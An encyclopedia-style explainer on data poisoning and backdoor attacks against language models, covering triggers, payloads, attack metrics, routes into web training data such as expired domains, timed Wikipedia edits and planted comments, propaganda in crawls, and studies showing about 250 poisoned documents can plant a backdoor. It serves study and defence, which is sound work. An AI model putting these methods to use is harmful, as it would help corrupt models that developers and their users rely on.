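# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on language models and other foundation models

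## What data poisoning and backdoor attacks are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a particular condition. That condition, called the trigger, may be a word in a prompt or a sticker on a road sign, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Most backdoors get into a model through poisoned data, but an attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also insert one by changing them directly. "Trojan" means much the same as "backdoor" in this field.

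In a worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers train a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The model answers Lima even when the user guesses Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, the researchers put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the target answer to match the user's guess. After training, the model answers Quito to a user who guesses Quito if the phrase comes before the question. Without the phrase, the model is still right about 88% of the time, so an owner who tests it on ordinary questions would not notice the change.

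The first known poisoning attack dates to 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. Early attacks mostly tried to make a classifier useless. Backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017, in image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The paper assumed that a malicious party ran the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor its training data and could only add a few samples. Against a face-recognition system with some 600,000 training images, five poisoned samples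 were enough to pass off one chosen image as the target person. About 50 were enough for a reusable pattern that worked more than 90% of the time, and a real pair of reading glasses could serve as the pattern.

### How a foundation model is built, and who supplies the parts

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other developers adapt to many uses. Its first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. This is more text than people could read, and anyone with a website can add to it.

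The later stages, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trains on example prompts paired with the desired responses, which may come from staff, outside contractors or public datasets. Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. A developer can train a separate reward model on those judgements and then train the language model to score well on it (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback), or can train the language model on the pairs directly (DPO, direct preference optimisation). Poisoned judgements can affect the language model under either method. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how, in RLHF, a few poisoned comparisons make the reward model give false scores when a trigger phrase is present, and the language model then learns from those scores. Many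 developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, for example by testing whether a command did what the user asked.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran this whole sequence on small models to make agents whose output runs as commands on a computer. They pretrained the models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used about 140,000 fine-tuning examples, about 9,400 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Because the data shrinks by orders of magnitude between the first stage and the last, a developer has a far better chance of checking the reinforcement-learning tasks than the pretraining text.

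Deployment gives attackers more opportunities. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access, but others publish them, so anyone can fine-tune the model and upload the result. Users also download adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model, from public repositories.

Any supplier could be an attacker, and the threat model describes what a given attacker knows, controls and wants. Hu and colleagues assume an outsider who can add documents making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and who knows nothing about the model's architecture or the tools it will use. An insider or contractor may be able to add only a few examples to a smaller, curated dataset. The most powerful attacker trains or uploads the model, and can alter the weights or the training procedure as well as the data. Gu and colleagues analysed outsourced training, in which the customer accepts the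 returned model if its accuracy on private data exceeds a threshold, and a model with a good backdoor passes that test. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call attacks by someone who trains or uploads the model "model poisoning", to distinguish them from data poisoning, in which the victim does the training.

Researchers disagree about how exposed the middle stages are. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually private and safe. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, stress that instruction and preference data often come from crowds that the developer does not fully control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, think attackers could infiltrate contractors, but note that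 few people have studied how feasible this is. The exposure presumably varies by developer.

### Why one model can learn both behaviours

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the targets. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the training of a backdoored model as a sum of two such losses:

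$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x^*,\,y_t)\in D_p} L\big(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_t\big)\right]$$

Here *f* is the model and *L* is the loss. The clean set *D<sub>c</sub>* pairs each input *x* with its proper output *y*. The poisoned set *D<sub>p</sub>* pairs inputs *x\** that contain the trigger with the attacker's chosen output *y<sub>t</sub>*. The poison rate is the share of training data that lies in *D<sub>p</sub>*. Researchers count it in documents, examples or tokens.

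An attacker who only poisons data never uses this formula. The developer minimises an ordinary loss over the whole dataset. Because that loss is a sum over examples, it splits into these two parts whether or not the developer knows about them.

Both parts can be small at once because they concern different inputs. A function can return "Lima" for one string and "Quito" for a longer one. Gu and colleagues imagine two networks, one that does the normal task and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is detected. The attacker cannot add a second network to the victim's architecture, but training can find weights that make one network do both jobs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large models, which can memorise fine details of their training data, including seemingly chance links between a rare feature and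 an output.

A rare trigger helps the attacker because clean text almost never contains it, so little in the clean sum opposes the payload. If the trigger were common in the clean data and always followed by normal answers, the two sums would push the model toward different responses to it.

The formula doesn't specify how the model should treat inputs that merely resemble the trigger, but training examples can. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and ended in refusals, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present.

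### Neighbouring attacks

Some poisoning uses no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which spam carried long runs of words from legitimate email, so that the retrained filter began to block real messages. Routine accuracy tests reveal this kind of damage, but they may miss a slant in a model's answers. Fendley and colleagues report on work in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses in the instruction data shifted a model's answers, including on matters that the poisoned examples did not cover. Because the slant needs no trigger, it affects every user of the model.

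The two kinds overlap. If the trigger is a topic, such as a well-known politician, everyone who asks about that politician sets off the backdoor, and for those users it works just like poisoning without a trigger.

Prompt injection and adversarial examples target a model that has already been trained. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts text into the model's input, perhaps through a web page it reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a model to make a mistake. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in honestly trained models, because the attacker has to find an existing weakness instead of choosing and installing one, as the maker of a backdoor does.

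An attack can combine the two. In one test, Hu and colleagues hid a string of odd characters in a support ticket or log file that the agent would read, which is also how a prompt injection arrives. The string contained no instruction, but the poisoned models sometimes responded to it with the attacker's command, and models without the poison never did. Liu and colleagues list tampering with the document collections that a chatbot searches among backdoor threats. This tampering doesn't change the model's weights, so under the definition used here it is an attack on a finished model.

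### What attackers want

The simplest payload makes the model useless by having it output gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues planted such a backdoor with as few as 250 documents. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their result does not by itself show that a more complex payload would be as easy to plant.

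Other payloads have more obvious uses. A trigger can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, or spread a false belief or a hostile opinion. It can make a coding assistant write insecure code. With an agent, the payload can be an action. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time without altering the model again. A trigger can also do purely financial harm by making the model's answers longer and so more expensive to produce.

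The last of these comes from *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), which also points out that the person who types the trigger may be on the attacker's side. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon would enter the trigger on purpose. If the backdoor produces insecure code or a malicious command, the user is more likely to be the victim, and the trigger has to reach the model some other way.

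### Kinds of trigger

Early attacks on text classifiers used rare strings. Liu and colleagues give the example of movie reviews with the meaningless token "cf" or "bb" inserted, all labelled negative regardless of what they said. Such strings almost never occur by accident, but a person or a filter can spot them as unusual, and someone has to add them to the input.

Ordinary phrases avoid both problems. One published trigger is the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Hu and colleagues used file paths that include the name of an AI company, which a user at that company might well type during normal work. The backdoor responded to the general pattern rather than to memorised paths. After SFT, their largest model ran the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned data.

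A trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure. Attackers have rewritten text in the style of the Bible or restructured sentences to open with a subordinate clause. The text stays grammatical, and a search for suspicious words finds nothing.

A trigger can also be based on meaning, so that no particular string has to appear. The main example in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is virtual prompt injection, in which the attacker poisons instruction data so that, on a chosen topic, the model answers as though its prompt contained an extra instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. Other researchers have used the apparent date as the trigger.

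Finally, attackers can use a trigger made of several parts. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), the two halves of the trigger arrive in different turns of a conversation. The attack succeeded in up to 99.65% of cases when both halves were present, but the poisoned Mistral-7B model showed the payload less than 10% of the time when only one was. Users are therefore less likely to activate the backdoor by chance.

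The choice of trigger can matter a great deal, though triggers are hard to compare. At the end of training, Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the company path, against 10.5% with the rare string. Some of this gap may be due to the tasks. The path appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a plausible answer, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install something.

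### How researchers measure a backdoor

Suppose someone tests the capital-city model on 200 questions of each kind, and the user's guess is wrong in every question. The numbers below are invented.

| Questions | What the tester counts | Count | Metric |
|---|---|---:|---|
| With the trigger | Answers that repeat the wrong guess | 188 | Attack success rate (ASR): 94% |
| Without the trigger | Correct answers | 176 | Clean accuracy: 88% |
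| Without the trigger | Answers that repeat the wrong guess | 4 | False trigger rate: 2% |
| With a similar phrase in place of the trigger | Answers that do not repeat the wrong guess | 170 | Near-trigger accuracy: 85% |

Only four of the 24 wrong answers without the trigger are the payload; the other 20 are ordinary mistakes. A phrase similar to the trigger set off the payload 30 times, so a defender might find this backdoor by chance without knowing the exact words.

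Studies define these metrics differently, so an attack success rate of 90% in one paper may not be comparable to 90% in another. When Souly and colleagues test a payload that switches the output from English to German, they define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch, which is 100% minus the false trigger rate. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) calls the false trigger rate the "accidental trigger rate" and averages the scores of a toxicity classifier instead of counting outputs. When the payload is gibberish, Souly and colleagues look for a jump in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. Hu and colleagues check whether the output contains the attacker's command.

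The number of attempts matters as well. Hu and colleagues mainly report Pass@32: they run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the payload appears at least once. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a 5% chance per attempt becomes about 81% over 32 attempts. For the path trigger in their largest model the measured figures were 50.9% for one attempt and 92.7% for 32. For the rare string they were 1.8% and 10.5%.

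In that last pair, the Pass@32 rate is lower than the formula predicts, since a uniform 1.8% chance per attempt would give about 44% over 32 attempts. The successes must have clustered in certain prompts and training runs, and the Pass@32 results of the three runs did range from 3.8% to 20.0%. Where the payload appeared at all, it appeared in roughly one attempt in six. Hu and colleagues justify using 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is the relevant measure of a user's risk on a single task.

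## How poisoned text gets into web training data

Most studies of poisoning assume that the poison is already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could put it there without guessing which pages a developer would collect. Both rely on web pages changing.

### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

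Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images themselves would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images again, and they may have changed since the dataset was made. Carlini and colleagues use the term split-view poisoning for attacks that exploit this. The simplest version is to buy a domain whose registration has lapsed and serve different images from the old addresses.

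The researchers looked for expired domains in ten datasets. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in any of them for $1,000, and 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. An attack can work with far fewer images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on it, the model mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time, even though they hadn't changed any captions.

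To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, they bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already done this, and found only a domain reseller whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

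The second attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when an article is copied. Because the snapshot software went through articles in a predictable order, Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Using these estimates and 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid changes, they estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

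Both attacks have partial remedies. A dataset's makers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and six of the ten datasets now have them. But checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

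Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about two billion web pages a month. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editors to undo a bad change. Common Crawl also matters far more to language models than Wikipedia does. It makes up 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, while Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the corpus itself.

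### Comments on other people's pages

Those shares come from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied an attacker with no website at all. This attacker posts comments on many ordinary pages and hopes that some end up in a training corpus. For that to happen, the page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software reduces the page to plain text, and the page must pass the developer's filters. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three:

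$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment survives extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues got the first number by scanning 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl. They got the other two by simulating the attack, to avoid harming real sites. They took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools that prepare Dolma 3. The third number is the product of three numbers, one for each filter. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages at each step.

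| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters assess whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends largely on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the comments did not survive significantly more often.

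Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. If each crawled page has a probability *p* of carrying a planted comment into the corpus, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents has to cover *n*/*p* pages on average:

$$\frac{250}{0.00134} \approx 186{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to post on 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automation. But the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comment sections, and an attacker would skip those. Only 3.4% of the 186,000 pages, about 6,300, have comment sections, so posting on these would be enough if every comment were published and never removed.

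In a separate count, at most 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. A saved page also doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator. Common Crawl had already fetched every page in the sample, but a real attacker can't know which pages the next crawl will include, or whether it will reach them before someone deletes the comment. The true number of attempts is therefore probably well above 6,300, but nobody has measured it. The result would also differ for a developer who used different filters.

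Anyone can pay to place an ad on thousands of sites, but this fails as a way to get text into Common Crawl, which saves a page as the server sends it, without running the JavaScript that a browser uses to fetch the ad. Graf and colleagues found that of more than a million ad slots in saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text ad. They then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but 75.9% held an embedded page from another domain, whose text the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% held readable text, but it was all Google's topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which a publisher has to approve.

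Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase them. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetition of an instruction in 1.0%. When the poison was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger string survived in only 6.7%.

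Rewriting removes most backdoors that depend on an odd string but leaves in most poisoned text that needs no trigger. False or slanted claims therefore have the best chance of reaching a model. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments containing such claims, the models' preferences shifted, at least before fine-tuning.

### Propaganda in the crawl

Governments also already publish slanted claims in bulk. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original content and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

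*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, checked whether this material had reached Common Crawl. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The number grew partly because the site gives crawlers a directory of its pages. Forty thousand pages would be only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, but DFRLab expects them to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. They could, because a small share of the whole web can be a large share of its content on a narrow topic, but the audit did not measure this effect.

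Counts of propaganda in web crawls depend on identifying the right sites. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports almost two million non-English documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. But "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and long-established newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine use it in their names. Brandizzi's counts go back to 2013, and about two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, so the total probably includes a lot of ordinary journalism. Brandizzi estimates that 2.68% of the documents are hardcore propaganda.

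### From the crawl into a model

A page in Common Crawl may not have been used to train any model, because developers filter the crawl. Some deliberately exclude propaganda, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Russian state sources. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect evidence by giving a model the opening of a text and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

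DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, for memorized text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so it could not show whether models have learned from them. DFRLab instead used a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. Given the article's first sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost verbatim.

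DFRLab ran the same test on Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian influence operation known as Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always end up in training data. Meta's filters may well have removed the site. But models can also learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, especially if it appeared only once or twice in training, so the result does not prove that the pages were absent. The RT result is firmer evidence because the model must have been trained on that text, though perhaps from a copy on another site.

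A site's design can matter as much as filtering in determining whether its text gets into training data. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. Most of its pages load their articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl archived the pages without the article text, as it did with the ads. But the firms' paid press releases were plain text, and the Llama model could recite one, about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

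Many pages from official state media pass through filters. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) reports 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, a filtered corpus built from Common Crawl, counting an article again each time a new crawl captured it. All countries' state media together made up 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but the share is much higher in languages with little web text and reaches 17.8% in Uyghur.

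The state media in the English data has also shifted toward outlets whose editorial line the government controls. These outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013, with the rest coming from independent public broadcasters, and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to publishers, most of them independent, that began blocking crawlers. State propaganda can therefore become a larger share of the news in a corpus even if governments publish no more of it.

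*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CulturaX, a public corpus, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. It found that 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that named political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Most of this text had spread to other sites first, so blocking official domains would not remove all of it.

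Commercial models had apparently learned from it as well. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first ten words of phrases typical of this material, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus.

### Effects on answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes what a model says. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older open model that had seen little Chinese, and then gave it ordinary fine-tuning in English. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Random Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the change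 came from training on more Chinese. The articles were also concentrated in a short extra stage of training, and might have much less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

The evidence from commercial models is consistent with this but weaker. Waight and colleagues asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. Chinese-language text might be more favourable to China even without state control. The researchers accept that none of their six studies is conclusive alone, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six together. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning, but they don't think the Chinese government has so far intended to influence models.

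The operators of the Pravda network may well intend to poison training data, but there is less evidence that they have done so. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes these results as meagre support for the "grooming" theory, which holds that propagandists publish text online to influence what language models say.

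Alyukov and colleagues think the bad answers come from gaps in the available information. If hardly anyone else has written about a claim, a chatbot that searches the web may find only the sites that invented it. The two studies used different prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable, and a test with 13 prompts can't rule out much. More importantly, neither figure isolates the effect of training. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda article may have just found it in a web search, which its developer can prevent by blocking the site. So far, researchers have found Pravda articles in a crawl and in chatbots' search results, but have not shown that any model learned from them in training.

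### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison web data openly, because they object to AI companies taking their work or to AI itself. The best-known project for text is Poison Fountain, a service that produces an endless supply of faulty code and prose. Website owners who take part set up their servers to pass this material to AI crawlers. The project's anonymous organisers say they work for major American AI companies, and Futurism quotes their aim as "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Crawler tarpits trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time, but the nonsense on those pages may also end up in a training corpus.

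*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely the output of such tools had spread. Three annotators first checked a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand. They found at least one defect in 68.0% of them, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic.

They then searched Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026 for pages from eight addresses where Reddit users had said that such tools were running. The archive contained 564 distinct documents generated by the tools, from three of the addresses. Most came from Nepenthes, a tarpit, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl.

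The numbers are low partly because few people take part. Of the 3,312 Reddit posts in which Zhang and colleagues found some action against AI, only 4.6% involved data poisoning. In Poison Fountain's own forum, the developer wrote more than half the posts. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* nevertheless describes a growing movement.

Poisoned text that does reach a crawl can survive filtering. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's prose through public filtering pipelines, which kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of it, depending on the pipeline. A pipeline for source code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost the same share as for real code. However, that pipeline takes code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. The researchers found one page of Nepenthes text in two FineWeb crawls containing more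 than 443 million documents.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The 250-document result is a poor guide to it because those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, with errors of many kinds. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data but are vulnerable to small amounts of error designed for a purpose. Unless the mistakes in Poison Fountain's output follow a consistent pattern, they are closer to random error, and its makers would probably need a far larger share of the training data than 14 documents to make a model noticeably worse.

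## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Until late 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed 0.1%. The team considered this realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their corpus, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Such an attacker would control almost 0.3% of the corpus.

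Even 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, they have to write more text whenever developers move to a larger dataset, so poisoning becomes harder as models grow.

### What a small share can do

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them with SFT and DPO. They tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product over another or to believe a false fact. The poisoned documents looked like chats, though not in the format the researchers later used for post-training.

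Three of the attacks survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. After the trigger, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack. The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive. The poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

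The researchers then reduced the amount of poison in the gibberish attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned data or the amount.

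### The same 250 documents at every size

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data, Souly and colleagues kept the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, and so trained 72 models in total.

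Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers gave a model 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 when the trigger was present, because text at that level was noticeably degraded. The average rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

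The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If an attack on the largest model had required poisoning 0.1% of its training tokens, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

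The timing also suggests a threshold in the number of documents. In charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. They reached that point about a quarter of the way through training when the data contained 500 poisoned documents, and about halfway through when it contained 250. With only 100, training would have ended just before that point. The smallest model needed more, perhaps 150 to 250, so the threshold is nearly constant but, if anything, falls slightly as models get larger.

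The earlier results fit this finding better when measured in tokens than in percentages. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a million poisoned tokens was the smallest amount that had a clear effect, and 100,000 was too little. In those by Souly and colleagues, 420,000 tokens worked and about 168,000 did not. The comparison is rough, because the documents Zhang and colleagues used were much shorter and their backdoor also had to survive post-training.

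### A second payload, and how it fades

Gibberish is a crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed training from a published, partly trained copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

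The amount of clean text that the model had already read made little difference either. Starting from copies saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, the researchers got a high success rate each time after four batches made up entirely of poison. (A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters.)

The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data had all produced almost perfect backdoors, but these faded at different speeds, and the researchers could not say why. Clean training could also help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident. In one experiment, the freshly poisoned model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected this, while the response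 to the real trigger faded only slowly.

Training directly against the payload was much more effective. After the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, who knew exactly which behaviour to correct. Developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, but they are unlikely to have examples that counter a payload they have never thought of.

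### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but OpenAI does not disclose enough about its fine-tuning service to explain the difference.

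With the German payload, GPT-3.5-turbo passed an 80% success rate at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{r^{\beta}}, \qquad r \approx 0.9$$

As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for *β* gives

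$$\beta \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/\text{ASR})\big)}{\ln(1/r)}$$

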